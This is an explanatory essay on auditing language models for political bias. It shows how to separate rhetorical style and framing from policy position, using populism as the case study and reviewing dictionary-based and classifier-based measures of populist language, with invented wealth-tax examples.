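# Separating rhetorical style from political position when auditing language models

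## Position, style and framing, and the disputed case of populism

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write an answer to whatever a user types. An audit of its political lean tests whether those answers favour one political side over another. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to do this. Some auditors give the model a political questionnaire, and others ask it to rate transcripts of presidential debates. Some have it answer as a supporter of one side and compare the result with its ordinary answers. One group asked for limericks about politicians and measured how warm the limericks were. Companies also run audits. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test that uses realistic, open-ended chats, where bias may be obvious or subtle.

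All these tests use text as evidence of what the model favours. That inference can be wrong, because a text's political style may not match the position it supports.

### A wealth tax written four ways

For example, a model might write four short passages about a proposed yearly tax of 2 per cent on fortunes above 50 million dollars.

| | Plain language | People-versus-elite language |
|---|---|---|
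| For the tax | The tax would raise revenue from the households most able to pay. Congress should pass it. | Working people pay tax on every hour they work while billionaires buy their way out. The people have carried this rigged system long enough. Congress should pass the tax. |
| Against the tax | The tax would cost a lot to collect and would reduce investment. Congress should reject it. | Ordinary families built this country with their own hands, and now the insiders in Washington want one more tax to feed themselves. The people have had enough. Congress should reject the tax. |

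The two rows differ in position, and the two columns differ mostly in style. A position, or stance, is what a text or model favours on a named issue, here for or against the tax. Style, or register, is how a writer says something, which covers vocabulary, tone, sentence form and manner of address.

The word "mostly" is needed because the right-hand column changes more than the tone. It also changes the framing, which is the selection and stressing of some aspects of an issue over others, by turning a question about revenue into a story about who has cheated whom. The plain passages have frames too, since one treats the tax as a matter of ability to pay and the other as a matter of investment. Emphasis is related to framing but easier to count. It covers which facts, arguments and actors a text includes and how much room each gets. A fifth passage could state no position and still lean towards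 the tax through its emphasis, by giving three sentences to the revenue and half a sentence to the risk that rich people move abroad.

Framing lies between style and position, and there is experimental evidence that it can change the position a model expresses. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) put matched pairs of questions to language models, each pair using one side's preferred terms in one version and the other side's in the other. A pair about the wealth tax, for example, might use "extreme wealth" in one version and "private savings" in the other. All seven models in the main analysis shifted towards the side whose terms the question used, both in free text and in multiple choice. For some models and formats, the answer changed from support to opposition or the reverse. Part of this shift may come from a tendency to agree with the user, which is a separate problem. Still, an auditor who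 treated contested terms as synonyms would have recorded different positions for the same model, depending on which term the question used.

An auditor who doesn't separate style from position can make two errors. The first is to infer a position from the style. Someone who associates talk of "the people" and "the insiders" with right-wing populist parties may mark the upper right passage as right-leaning, although it supports a tax that the left usually proposes. The second is to miss a position because the tone is neutral. The upper left passage is calm and brief, but it includes a recommendation to Congress. A model that ended every briefing on the subject with that recommendation would have a firm position that its tone didn't reveal.

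Mistaking style for position, or position for style, leads developers to the wrong fix. If a model uses people-versus-elite language for both sides but is reported to lean right, training it towards left-wing policies would unbalance its positions and might not change the language. If a model subtly favours the tax, softening its vocabulary might not change that lean. Aldahoul and colleagues also note that fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, can introduce new biases that depend on the preferences of the people who supervise it.

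Some auditors already measure style separately from content. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) scores both "content bias", meaning the frames a model uses and the people and institutions it names, and "stylistic bias", meaning how positive or negative its words are. This treats framing as part of content, and populism is the hardest case for deciding whether that is right.

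### What kind of thing populism is

Populist framing presents politics as a struggle between a virtuous people and a corrupt elite. Its two components are people-centrism, which praises the people as one body, and anti-elitism, which blames an elite. Either can occur without the other, so *Identifying Fine-grained Forms of Populism in Political Discourse* (2025) sorts sentences by whether they contain neither component, only people-centrism, only anti-elitism, or both. The two passages in the right-hand column of the table contain both components.

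According to *Populism Meets AI* (2025), most political scientists now accept the moral struggle between people and elite as a defining feature of populism. They disagree about whether populism is an ideology, a way of talking, a style of performance or a method of winning power. The dispute matters to an auditor because it bears on whether a model that writes in populist terms has taken a position at all.

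The most widely cited definition of populism comes from the political scientist Cas Mudde. *The Populist Zeitgeist* (Mudde, 2004) defines it as an ideology that divides society into two uniform and hostile camps, "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite", and holds that politics should express the people's general will. Mudde excludes two everyday meanings of the word, which he thinks are better called "demagogy" and "opportunism". The first is emotional, simplistic pub talk, and the second is policy meant to buy votes, such as a tax cut just before an election. Populism is a "thin-centred" ideology, with only a few core concepts, so it combines easily with fuller ones such as socialism or nationalism. The fuller ideology to which a speaker attaches populist framing, whether left, right or other, is called the host ideology.

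On this account, populist framing is substantive in a limited sense. It involves claims about who is virtuous and who ought to rule, but it does not imply a position on policy questions such as the rate of a wealth tax. Mudde calls populism "moralistic rather than programmatic" and rejects definitions based on style. Charismatic leaders and direct communication help populists, but they do not make someone a populist.

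Aslanidis (2016), in *Is populism an ideology?*, accepts that populism sets the people against the elite but rejects calling it an ideology. Aslanidis argues that an ideology should point to a reasonably coherent set of policies, and it is hard to find one that Bernie Sanders shares with Donald Trump, or Venezuela's Hugo Chávez with Italy's Silvio Berlusconi. Calling the ideology "thin-centred" does not help much, because veganism and Euroscepticism would then be thin ideologies too. Aslanidis instead treats populism as a discursive frame, a way of describing grievances as a battle between people and elites. The frame has content, since it includes a diagnosis of what has gone wrong, but it does not commit the speaker to any policy. It can also be present to different degrees, which makes it better suited to measurement than the ideology label, which encourages yes-or-no classification.

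*Rethinking Populism* (Moffitt and Tormey, 2014) defines populism as a political style, meaning a repertoire of performance. Moffitt and Tormey looked at leaders whom scholars generally accept as populists and found three common features: an appeal to "the people", a sense of crisis or threat, and "bad manners", such as slang, swearing and a disregard for how politicians are supposed to behave. They think style and content overlap in modern politics, and that a leader who speaks for "the people" helps to create that group, so they do not regard populist framing as only presentation. Their "style" therefore includes framing as well as register. They also think the features cannot be added up one at a time, since nearly every mainstream politician speaks in the name of the people at some point without being partly populist as a result.

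The remaining theory treats populism as a political strategy rather than a property of text. In *Democracy's Resilience to Populism's Threat*, Weyland defines it as one in which a dominant and usually charismatic leader draws direct support from a large, mostly unorganised following. The leader's programme can be almost anything. In Latin America, Alberto Fujimori in Peru pushed market reforms, Chávez returned to state intervention, and Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil was a cultural conservative. Under this definition, populist framing is one of the leader's tools. A language model has no following and seeks no office, so strictly speaking it could not be populist, though it could write rhetoric for a leader who was. Still, *Populism Meets AI* points out that the strategic school also regards people-versus-elite language as one of populism's distinctive features.

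### The case for counting it as a position

Populist framing makes claims, which is the best reason to treat it as a position. Review of Democracy's *Again, What Is Populism?* (2024) separates Mudde's definition into a claim about how society divides and a claim about the general will. A reader can deny either claim, and survey researchers depend on that. *Recalibrating populism measurement tools* (2022) reproduces questions from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, an international election survey, that ask respondents whether they agree that "the people, and not politicians, should make our most important policy decisions", that most politicians do not care about the people, and that compromise in politics is really selling out one's principles. People who agree with all three would probably also differ from others about referendums, or about what a coalition government may bargain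 away.

Populism's claims also have opposites, and Mudde names two. Elitism divides society in the same way but wants the moral elite to rule, while pluralism denies that the people are one body with one will. If a model always put the popular will above parliaments and courts when asked directly, it would be taking a side in a real dispute, and an audit that classified this as tone would miss an important political position.

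The argument succeeds, since the cases show clearly enough that populism does not make the position left-wing or right-wing.

 

Political groups with nearly every kind of programme have used the same frame. The early Green parties and the radical-right Austrian Freedom Party both despised "the political elite". Mudde also describes a British dispute in which both sides used the frame. The Countryside Alliance, a rural campaign group, described Tony Blair's Labour government as an alien elite that threatened the way of life of the real English people, while Labour presented itself as the champion of the true English people against upper-class privilege. Programmes have also reversed within one country. *Speaking populism* (2025) notes that American populists of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries wanted the government to own key parts of transport, finance and communications,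 while those of the early twenty-first often opposed government ownership. This reversal would be hard to explain if the frame brought its own economic policy.

### Presidential campaigns from 1952 to 1996

Bonikowski and Gidron made a more systematic check in *The Populist Style in American Politics* (2016), using automated text analysis on 2,406 speeches that US presidential candidates gave between 1952 and 1996. They looked for claims that set a virtuous people, as the only legitimate source of power, against a corrupt elite. Their summary for general readers, *Trump and Sanders aren't blazing new trails* (2016), adds that the speeches came from the last two months before each election. It gives an example from the 1992 campaign, in which Bill Clinton contrasted the "slick Washington operator", who got whatever he wanted, with the person who cleaned the streets and got a tax increase.

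Candidates of both parties used populist language throughout the period, and their distance from power strongly predicted how much they used. Sitting presidents and former vice presidents used it least, followed by members of Congress and then governors, while candidates who held no elected office used it most. Individual candidates' use of it also changed between campaigns. In 1952, 42 per cent of Dwight Eisenhower's speeches contained populist language. In 1956, when he was president and could no longer run as an outsider, the figure was 11 per cent. Clinton's share fell by 28 percentage points between 1992 and 1996, and Richard Nixon's by 14 points between 1968 and 1972.

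A drop that large in four years fits a change in Eisenhower's situation much better than a change in his beliefs, though some of his views may also have changed. Bonikowski and Gidron conclude that populism is best measured as an attribute of claims rather than as a stable property of the politicians who make them. The evidence comes from two parties in one country, and the share of speeches that use the populist frame is a poor guide to how heavily each speech relied on it. Still, the evidence is enough to show that a speaker's party cannot be inferred from the frame alone.

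The choice of villain is more informative. Democrats tended to attack economic elites, while most Republicans attacked politicians and bureaucrats. The two right-hand passages on the wealth tax differ in the same way. The clue is imperfect, since Clinton, a Democrat, attacked Washington. *Speaking populism* explains the pattern through the host ideology, which identifies groups to trust and groups to suspect. For example, people on the left who worry about the environment can readily blame corporations. A populist version of the same complaint tends to be ineffective on the right, where there is no such ready culprit.

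The paper tested this on 18,984 people recruited through a quiz about populism in *The Guardian*. Some participants explained a national problem as the work of responsible actors, and others as the result of impersonal circumstances. The first framing produced more populist language across issues, and the increases followed participants' ideologies as expected. The participants were volunteers who had just finished the quiz, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other people. The link between frame and ideology is still plausible, and it means the two will often appear together in ordinary text even though neither implies the other.

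### A separate scale

The working rule is to score populist framing on its own scale, separate from left and right. A passage about the wealth tax gets one score for its position on the tax and another for people-centrism and anti-elitism, and the auditor notes separately which group it blames. The two right-hand passages both score high on populist framing but take opposite positions on the tax. When a model answers a direct question about whether the people should overrule parliament, the auditor records the answer as a position on that issue and does not count it towards left or right.

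*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models to compete for votes. Before the training, a model's campaign statement used vague patriotic language about a "defender of our Constitution" and named no opponent. Afterwards, the statements accused the "radical progressive left" of assaulting the Constitution. *Moloch's Bargain* describes this as a move into populism, but a single score would hide that the text acquired both an us-versus-them form and a partisan target. It is not certain that the change in form was populist, because Mudde requires the enemy to be an elite, whereas Moffitt and Tormey allow it to be some other group, such as immigrants. An auditor who records the form and the target separately can report both changes without first choosing between the two theories.

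The same rule applies to the ideas that usually accompany populism. *Politics as Usual?* (Bonikowski, Luo and Stuhler, 2022) extended the study of presidential campaigns to 2020 and measured populism, nationalism and authoritarianism separately, because radical-right campaigns commonly combine them. A combined measure could attribute to populism a political lean that comes from nationalism.

### Why "unbiased" has no agreed zero point

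A scale of populist framing has an obvious lowest point, a text that neither praises the people nor blames an elite. That point is not neutral, because such a text may be pluralist or elitist. Neutrality is even harder to define on the left-right scale, which has no obvious lowest point, yet governments and companies have begun to ask for it.

The US Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) set out two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, for the language models that the federal government buys. A letter from the Department of Energy (2026) says that agencies must enforce both in procurement. GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* explains that, under the second principle, a model should be a nonpartisan tool, without intentionally encoded political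 judgments unless a user prompts for them. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses a different standard, that the model should treat opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported that the company also conceded there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

The government's wording concerns what developers intend, while Anthropic's concerns how answers treat the two sides, so a model could pass one test and fail the other. Philosophers had already faced this difficulty. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. Rawls argued that no state could have all three, and he gave up on neutrality of effect because institutions inevitably bias the social climate in which people form their views.

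The wealth tax shows why each candidate for a neutral zero point fails. The midpoint between the two sides might be a tax at half the rate, but Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that moderate views are political positions too. Refusing to answer is not neutral either, because inaction favours whichever side is already stronger, which in a country without a wealth tax is the side against it. Bare facts can also mislead. Fisher and colleagues imagine a model that is asked how much of a budget should go to schools and replies that the current share is 30 per cent, which some readers will take as approval of that figure. Presenting every reasonable view requires someone to decide which views are reasonable. Fisher and colleagues conclude that neutrality is a matter of degree, and that developers should choose among approximations according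 to the context.

Average public opinion is another candidate, but it would give a different neutral point in each country and decade. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, observe that researchers who compare models with public opinion or the centre of a political test do not argue that either is neutral. They propose defining neutrality using s₁ and s₂, the approval an answer receives from each side of an issue, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the answers for which no alternative raises one side's approval without lowering the other's, the neutral answer is the one with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|.

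Stray and colleagues tested this definition with 7,434 American participants and 20 contested issues. The neutral answer was most often one with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs, and the two sides' approval of such answers differed by less than 5 per cent on average. The definition is attractive and gives a working zero for a given issue and population, but it does not separate position from style. Participants' ratings of approval, fairness and bias moved together so closely that Stray and colleagues treat them as a single attitude, and a low rating does not show whether the reader disliked the recommendation or how the model expressed it.

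Aldahoul and colleagues describe the pattern of positions a model expresses and compare it with the positions of members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and voters, rather than measuring its distance from a neutral point. They note that bias in statistics is the distance between an estimate and the truth, and that "political bias" lacks such a reference point because nobody has defined political neutrality well. Their 43 models looked moderate overall, but the average concealed strongly partisan positions that differed in direction from topic to topic. A model could therefore score as exactly neutral on an auditor's scale and still firmly favour a wealth tax. Auditors can avoid relying on a neutral point by reporting positions issue by issue, beside those of known groups. They can also compare a model's answers to two versions of the same question, because the difference between two scores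 does not depend on where the scale begins.

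## Counting populist language with dictionaries

The simplest way to score populist framing on its own scale is with a dictionary, a fixed list of words or patterns whose frequency in a text is used to measure a concept. An answer that mentions "corrupt elites" three times scores higher than an equally long answer that mentions them once. A dictionary can score a million answers with very little computation, and anyone who doubts a result can look up which words produced it. The main weakness is that the count is the same whether a model makes an accusation or only reports one.

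### From a word list to a score

*Populist Attitudes Among the Electorate* (Gründl, 2021) presents a German dictionary of populist terms for analyzing what parties and politicians post on Facebook and Twitter. Gründl started from older German and English lists, added synonyms from a thesaurus, and combined words for elites or for the people with suitable adjectives and verbs. This gave 12,943 candidate terms. Gründl dropped the many terms that rarely appeared in real posts, read examples of the rest, and kept a term if roughly eight out of ten uses were populist. "Das System" ("the system") failed this test because politicians often used it for pensions, health care or public broadcasting. The final dictionary has 238 terms.

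Choosing terms means trading precision against recall. Precision is the share of matched passages that really are populist, and recall is the share of populist passages that the list matches. A list containing only "corrupt elite" would have high precision and low recall. Adding "experts" would catch more populist passages, but also many harmless ones. Gründl addressed this by using longer patterns such as "so-called experts", which is much more likely to be hostile than "experts" alone.

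A computer then searches the text for the terms. In simple lists, a word stem matches every word that begins with it, so "elit-" matches "elite", "elites" and "elitist". Gründl used regular expressions, which allow more flexible patterns. For example, one pattern can match "crooked" or "dishonest" followed by "politics", "politician" or "politicians". Many text-analysis programs first reduce every word to its stem, but in German this would have merged *Bürger* (citizen), *bürgen* (to vouch) and *Burg* (castle).

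Longer texts contain more matches, so the analyst divides the count by length, in one of two ways:

Word score = 100 × matching words ÷ all words

Sentence score = 100 × sentences with at least one match ÷ all sentences

The choice of unit, such as sentence or post, can change the result a lot. On Facebook, 5.1 per cent of the sentences from Germany's AfD and its leaders contained a term from Gründl's list, against 3.9 per cent for the Swiss People's Party, another radical-right party. Counted by post, the figures were 34 and 10 per cent, because the AfD wrote very long posts, which had more chances to include a match. In the same way, an auditor who compared models by the share of answers containing a populist term would overstate the populism of a model that wrote longer answers.

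Some uses also need a threshold above which a speaker counts as populist. Gründl suggests 2 per cent of Facebook sentences but acknowledges that any cut-off is arbitrary. Germany's Left party averaged 1.9 per cent, just below the threshold, but Sahra Wagenknecht, one of its leading candidates in 2017, reached 4.4 per cent, while the party's own page had 0.6 per cent. A threshold fitted to politicians has no particular meaning for a chatbot, so an auditor would do better to report the score itself and compare it between models or prompts.

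### Two answers about the wealth tax

Suppose that two chatbots answer a question about the wealth tax. One of them writes:

> Working people pay tax on every hour they work. The elites in Washington have betrayed them, and corrupt insiders write the rules. It is time ordinary families took their country back. Congress should pass the wealth tax.

The other takes no side and describes the debate:

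> Populist supporters of the wealth tax say that corrupt elites have betrayed ordinary families. Opponents of the tax use similar language about politicians in Washington. Economists disagree about how much money the tax would raise, and their estimates vary with the assumptions used.

Both answers have 40 words in four sentences. *Measuring populism* (Rooduijn and Pauwels, 2011) provides a suitable word list for scoring them, built for party manifestos. The English version has about fifteen entries, including "elit-", "corrupt-", "betray-" and "politici-".

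| | Populist answer | Answer that reports populists |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | elites, betrayed, corrupt | corrupt, elites, betrayed, politicians |
| Word score | 3 ÷ 40 = 7.5 per cent | 4 ÷ 40 = 10 per cent |
| Sentence score | 1 ÷ 4 = 25 per cent | 2 ÷ 4 = 50 per cent |

The neutral answer scores higher on both measures, because the list takes no account of the words "supporters of the wealth tax say".

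A dictionary can just as easily miss populist language. The two people-versus-elite passages in the earlier wealth-tax example contain complaints about billionaires who "buy their way out" and about "the insiders in Washington", but both score zero because neither contains any word from the list.

The invented answers also score far above real party manifestos. In Western Europe, dictionary words made up on average 0.099 per cent of the text in manifestos from parties that scholars usually regard as populist, and 0.036 per cent in those from other parties. At the higher rate, a 200-word answer would contain an average of 0.2 matches, so most answers would score zero and a few would score 0.5 per cent or more. A hundred such answers would contain about 20 matches at the populist rate and 7 at the ordinary rate, which is usually enough to distinguish the two rates. Dictionaries are therefore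 much better at comparing large sets of answers than at classifying a single answer.

### Agreement with human readers

Rooduijn and Pauwels checked their word list against human coding of the same manifestos, which came from the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany and Italy. Rooduijn later added France, and the larger comparison covered 70 manifestos. Thirteen trained coders read the texts paragraph by paragraph and counted a paragraph as populist only if it both referred to the people and criticised elites. Criticism of a particular party or politician counted only if the text presented the target as a representative of an elite in general.

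The coders agreed fairly well. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for people-centrism and 0.69 for anti-elitism, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level expected by chance.

The dictionary covers only anti-elitism. References to the people were nearly impossible to detect with single words, since "we" in a manifesto may mean "we the people" or "we the party". Even so, the dictionary scores and the coders' scores correlated at 0.81, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

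This is good agreement, but it is for whole manifestos, where errors on single passages can cancel out. Large errors are also possible. The coders found populism in 10.5 per cent of the paragraphs in the 2002 manifesto of Pim Fortuyn's party, which many experts describe as populist, but the dictionary gave that manifesto a below-average score. Rooduijn found eight of the dictionary's results hard to explain, compared with three of the coders', and relied on the coders for later work.

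Gründl compared three German lists on the same social media posts: the new list, the German version of Rooduijn and Pauwels's dictionary, and a list that Pauwels published in 2017. Gründl checked the results against surveys in which political scientists rated how populist or anti-elitist each party was, and also computed split-half reliability, which measures how closely two random halves of a list agree.

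| German list | Terms | Correlation with expert ratings | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooduijn and Pauwels | 20 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Pauwels (2017) | 36 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Gründl | 238 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

Gründl's list does best and is also the broadest, covering praise of the people and demands for popular rule as well as attacks on elites. Some of the gain in reliability comes from its length, because chance matters less in a longer list. The correlation of 0.83 may also be slightly inflated, because Gründl looked at how the use of each term correlated with expert ratings when choosing terms, although only to flag terms for a closer look. Because the experts rated parties, the comparison can't show whether the list picks out the right sentences. Gründl says a check against human-coded text could increase trust in the results.

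The word list that Bonikowski and Gidron used on American campaign speeches is one of the older ones, which Gründl criticises for relying mostly on the message that elites are corrupt. An auditor could follow one model across prompts as Bonikowski and Gidron followed one candidate across campaigns. But their measure gives each speech a yes-or-no score, which needs a correction for length because longer speeches, like the AfD's long posts, are more likely to contain a listed word.

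### Why a high score on one component is not enough

Populist framing requires both people-centrism and anti-elitism, so a score for it should be high only when both are high. An average does not guarantee this. Suppose that an auditor puts the two components on a scale from 0 to 10 and scores two models:

| | People-centrism | Anti-elitism | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
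| Model B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Model A ranks as more populist if we average the two scores, although it hardly mentions the people and may simply write a lot about lobbying scandals. Model B ranks higher if we use the minimum, which is the lower of the two scores. If populism requires both components, the minimum is the better rule because it doesn't let a high score on one make up for a low score on the other.

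Researchers who measure populist attitudes among voters also have to choose between averaging scores and taking the minimum, and the choice affects their findings. In a nine-country study using one questionnaire, averages and minimums calculated from the same responses correlated at only 0.39 in France and 0.63 in the United States. People with high average scores tended to distrust political institutions. This link nearly disappeared in eight of the nine countries when the minimum was used, because dislike of elites alone had produced it.

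The two components can also diverge in political speech. During the 2015–16 campaign, Donald Trump's use of "we" and "the people" rose sharply while his references to "them" fell. Since the 2020 campaign, his references to elites and to "them" have risen, while "we" and "the people" have stayed below their earlier level. An average of the two components could stay flat despite such changes.

In manifestos, anti-elitism alone works tolerably well as a shortcut for measuring populism, since Rooduijn found that almost every paragraph attacking elites also referred to the people. The reverse did not hold, and the two components were almost uncorrelated across manifestos (0.04). There is little reason to expect the shortcut to work for chatbots, which may criticise powerful companies in an answer about competition law without appealing to a virtuous people.

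Words for the people are probably much more common than words for a corrupt elite, so the minimum of the two raw frequencies would nearly always be the anti-elitism score. Before taking the minimum, the auditor should put both scores on a common scale, for example by measuring how many standard deviations each model is from the average of all models.

The auditor also has to decide how close together the components must be. A model that praised citizens in one answer and criticised bankers in another would score on both without setting one group against the other. Requiring both components in the same paragraph, as the manifesto coders did, avoids this. Requiring both in the same sentence would miss the invented populist answer, which mentions working people and ordinary families in its first and third sentences but the elites in its second. Gründl's score counts a sentence if it contains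 one term of either kind. To require both, an auditor could split the 238 patterns into separate lists for the people and the elite.

None of this solves the problem of reported speech. The neutral answer about the wealth tax has both components in its opening sentence.

### Where the counts mislead

Reported speech and negation matter more for chatbots than for politicians, because users often ask chatbots what other people think and chatbots often correct claims. A dictionary counts "there is no evidence that the officials were corrupt" the same as an accusation. Gründl considered that irony and negation might cause errors but saw no significant problems with them in politicians' posts, which makes sense because a politician who writes about corrupt elites is usually accusing someone. An auditor can exclude text in quotation marks and matches that follow "no evidence", but a short list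 of exceptions can't catch every way of attributing a claim to someone else.

Other errors come from terms specific to one country or period. Dutch populists attack the *regenten*, a word for the closed group that ruled the country from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century, and the Italian list includes *partitocrazia*, or rule by parties. A translated core list would miss both. Gründl's list counts "direct democracy" and several German words for a referendum as populist. A call for national referendums may well express distrust of parliament in Germany, but in Switzerland, where citizens regularly vote on national questions, a factual answer about how the country is governed could contain a match in almost every sentence. Lists also become outdated. One drawn up in 2011 has no entry for "drain the swamp", the slogan from Trump's 2016 campaign.

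Anti-elite words can also lean left or right. The 2017 list by Pauwels includes German words for capitalists, big corporations, monopolies and the moneyed aristocracy, which are mostly targets of the left. It also includes "Eurocrats", a more common target on the right. On Gründl's data, the Swiss People's Party scored about the same with this list as the Swiss Social Democrats, and the radical-right Freedom Party did not rank as the most populist party in Austria. The choice of words is a likely reason, though Gründl did not test this.

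In an audit, an error in the dictionary could be mistaken for a property of the model. Left and right tend to blame different elites, so an auditor whose list included "Wall Street" but not "bureaucrats" would find more populism in a model's left-wing answers than in its right-wing ones, even if the model used populist framing equally in both. To check for this, the auditor can write matched populist passages for each side of an issue and see whether they get similar scores.

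All these dictionaries come from texts by politicians, and part of their accuracy depends on that. In party manifestos, for example, "taxes" mostly appears in promises to cut them, so the word can indicate right-wing economic policy. But it will appear in chatbot answers about a wealth tax whatever position they take. Gründl warns of a similar problem with news articles, where a term such as "established parties" might often be a plain description rather than an attack. Chatbot explanations usually read more like news articles than campaign posts. Gründl's list also contains the German for "so-called", "traditions", "admit" and "majority of the", all ordinary wording in explanatory prose.

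Good agreement with human coders on manifestos is therefore weak evidence that a list will work on chatbot answers. Before relying on one, an auditor should have people code a sample of the model's answers, with a separate label for populist claims that the model reports without endorsing. The auditor can then measure the list's precision and recall on that sample to judge how far to trust its scores. If precision is low, the list can still find passages for people to check by hand. According to Gründl, the researchers who made the older German lists recommend using them this way.

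### General word categories

Some researchers use general word counts instead of a list made for populism. They usually use Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns, emotions, money and swearing. *The Sound of Populism* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied LIWC to 308 inaugural and State of the Union addresses by US presidents, from 1789 to 2025. The populism scores came from a classifier trained on labelled examples, and the analysis looked for which of 94 LIWC measures went with higher scores. The study did not test whether LIWC can detect populism.

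Right-wing populism was associated with fewer articles, prepositions and adverbs, and more words about feeling and power. People-centrism was associated with more words about money and social life, and fewer words expressing positive emotion. Wang and colleagues conclude that populist language is direct, assertive and informal in a controlled way.

The evidence for informality is weak because its large positive coefficient belongs to a category that overlaps with others in the analysis. In LIWC, "informal" is a parent category that includes swearing, internet slang, words of assent such as "yes", and hesitations, and the analysis used the parent and its parts together. For anti-elitism, the coefficient was 3.37 for informal language and −3.27 for assent. An extra word of assent raises both counts, so its net effect is only 0.10. The net effect is 0.10 for hesitations, 0.22 for internet slang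 and −1.66 for swearing.

Some of the results may also be due to chance. With 94 predictors and a 5 per cent significance threshold, about five would be significant in each analysis even if none had any real connection with populism, and six were significant for people-centrism.

LIWC mostly measures register, with some categories for topics such as money. A speaker can be blunt and emotional without mentioning the people or an elite, so these counts are a poor substitute for a populism score. They are more useful for checking test materials. If an auditor writes one answer for a wealth tax and another against it, LIWC can show whether the answers differ in emotional words or pronouns. If they do, a difference in readers' ratings may come from the answers' tone rather than their position on the tax.

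## Populism classifiers trained on labelled text

A dictionary misses populist language that contains none of its words. A classifier can avoid this problem by learning signs of populism from examples that people have labelled.

Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 chatbot answers about a wealth tax, and readers label 300 of them as populist. A simple classifier gives each word a weight. "Insiders" gets a positive weight if it appears mostly in the populist answers, and "revenue" gets a negative one if it appears mostly in the others. To score a new answer, the classifier adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. Newer classifiers start from a language model that has already learned how context changes meaning, so they can distinguish "the elite betrayed us" from "elite athletes".

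Researchers usually hold back some of the labelled texts and test the classifier on them. They often report F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 ranges from 0 to 1, and it is low if either precision or recall is low. But a high F1 only shows that the classifier can predict the labels. If all 300 populist answers came from one chatbot, and only those answers ended with "Hope this helps!", a classifier could get a perfect F1 by looking for that phrase. The held-back answers would not reveal the mistake, because the populist ones would contain the phrase too.

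### Labelling whole parties as populist

Di Cocco and Monechi tried to measure populism in election manifestos without paying people to read them. Their method, summarised in *Corrigendum and addendum to: How Populist are Parties?* (2022), took its labels from the PopuList, an expert classification of European parties. It labelled every sentence in the manifestos of parties listed as populist as populist, including sentences about roads or pensions, and every sentence from the other parties as non-populist.

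They trained a separate model for each of six countries on 70 per cent of the sentences and applied it to the remaining 30 per cent. A manifesto's score was the share of its held-back sentences that the model classed as populist. The correlations between the parties' scores and three expert measures of populism ranged from 0.77 to 0.85.

Jankowski and Huber (2023), in *When Correlation Is Not Enough*, argued that the method made this agreement almost inevitable. The models learned to reproduce the PopuList, which already agrees closely with other expert surveys. Jankowski and Huber write a party's score at a given election as:

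Score = PopuList label (0 or 1) + classification errors

A model without errors would give every listed party a score of 1 at every election, so any change in a party's score over time comes from the model's errors. The error-free scores would correlate strongly with the surveys but contain no information beyond the list.

Those errors could still have followed real changes in rhetoric. In the *Appendix to: 'When Correlation Is Not Enough'* (2022), Jankowski and Huber looked for such a link using V-Party, a dataset in which experts rate parties at each election. They found no meaningful relationship within the 15 parties that had enough data. This is weak evidence by itself because V-Party's ratings change little over time, but it doesn't support the idea that the scores tracked changes in populism.

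The labels also described the text poorly. Rooduijn and Pauwels's coders had found populist content in only about 15 per cent of the paragraphs in the most populist manifesto they read. Most of the sentences that Di Cocco and Monechi labelled populist were probably about something else, and the models could have learned from that other content instead.

### Party names, Catalan and left-wing policy

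To find out what the classifiers had learned, Jankowski and Huber identified the words that most influenced the models' predictions. For Germany, the top two were "link" and "afd", which come from the names of the Left party and Alternative for Germany (AfD), the two German parties on the list. The model classed every sentence containing "afd" as populist, along with 143 of the 147 Left party sentences containing "link".

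The word "afd" appeared in 70.7 per cent of the AfD sentences that the model classed as populist. Removing the sentences that name the party lowers the AfD's score from 0.21 to 0.07. The party could probably have lowered its score a lot by writing "we" instead of its own name.

The next three German words were "public", "social" and "employed", which suggest ordinary left-wing policy. The Left party had stood in every election in the data and the AfD in only two, so about 87 per cent of the sentences labelled populist came from left-wing manifestos, and the model learned to treat left-wing positions as evidence of populist style. When Jankowski and Huber removed the party names and retrained the model, it relied even more on left-wing policy and no longer identified the AfD as populist, although experts rate the AfD as by far the most populist party in Germany.

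Other countries had similar problems. For the Netherlands, four of the five most important words were party names. For Spain, four of the five were Catalan, because the only Catalan manifestos in the training data came from En Comú Podem, a party labelled populist. The party scored 0.94. For France and Italy, the top words did not point to any clear concept.

Even the length of the text units affected the scores. The German data mistakenly included the Left party's 2005 manifesto twice, once split into long paragraphs and once into single sentences. Jankowski and Huber show in their appendix that the paragraph version got a very low score and the sentence version got a high one.

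### Plausible scores from the wrong manifestos

Only 4 of the 27 Austrian manifestos carried the right label. All the text labelled as coming from the Freedom Party, Austria's radical-right populist party, came from the Social Democrats or the conservative People's Party. That text still received high populism scores. Text under most of the non-populist labels received low scores, even where it came from the Freedom Party.

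This could happen because sentences from the same manifesto appeared in both the training and the test data. If a People's Party manifesto is mislabelled "Freedom Party 2006", all its sentences count as populist. The model learns the manifesto's vocabulary and then classes many of its test sentences as populist. The Freedom Party therefore gets a high score, which matches its rating in the expert survey, even though the model was given no sentences from the Freedom Party itself.

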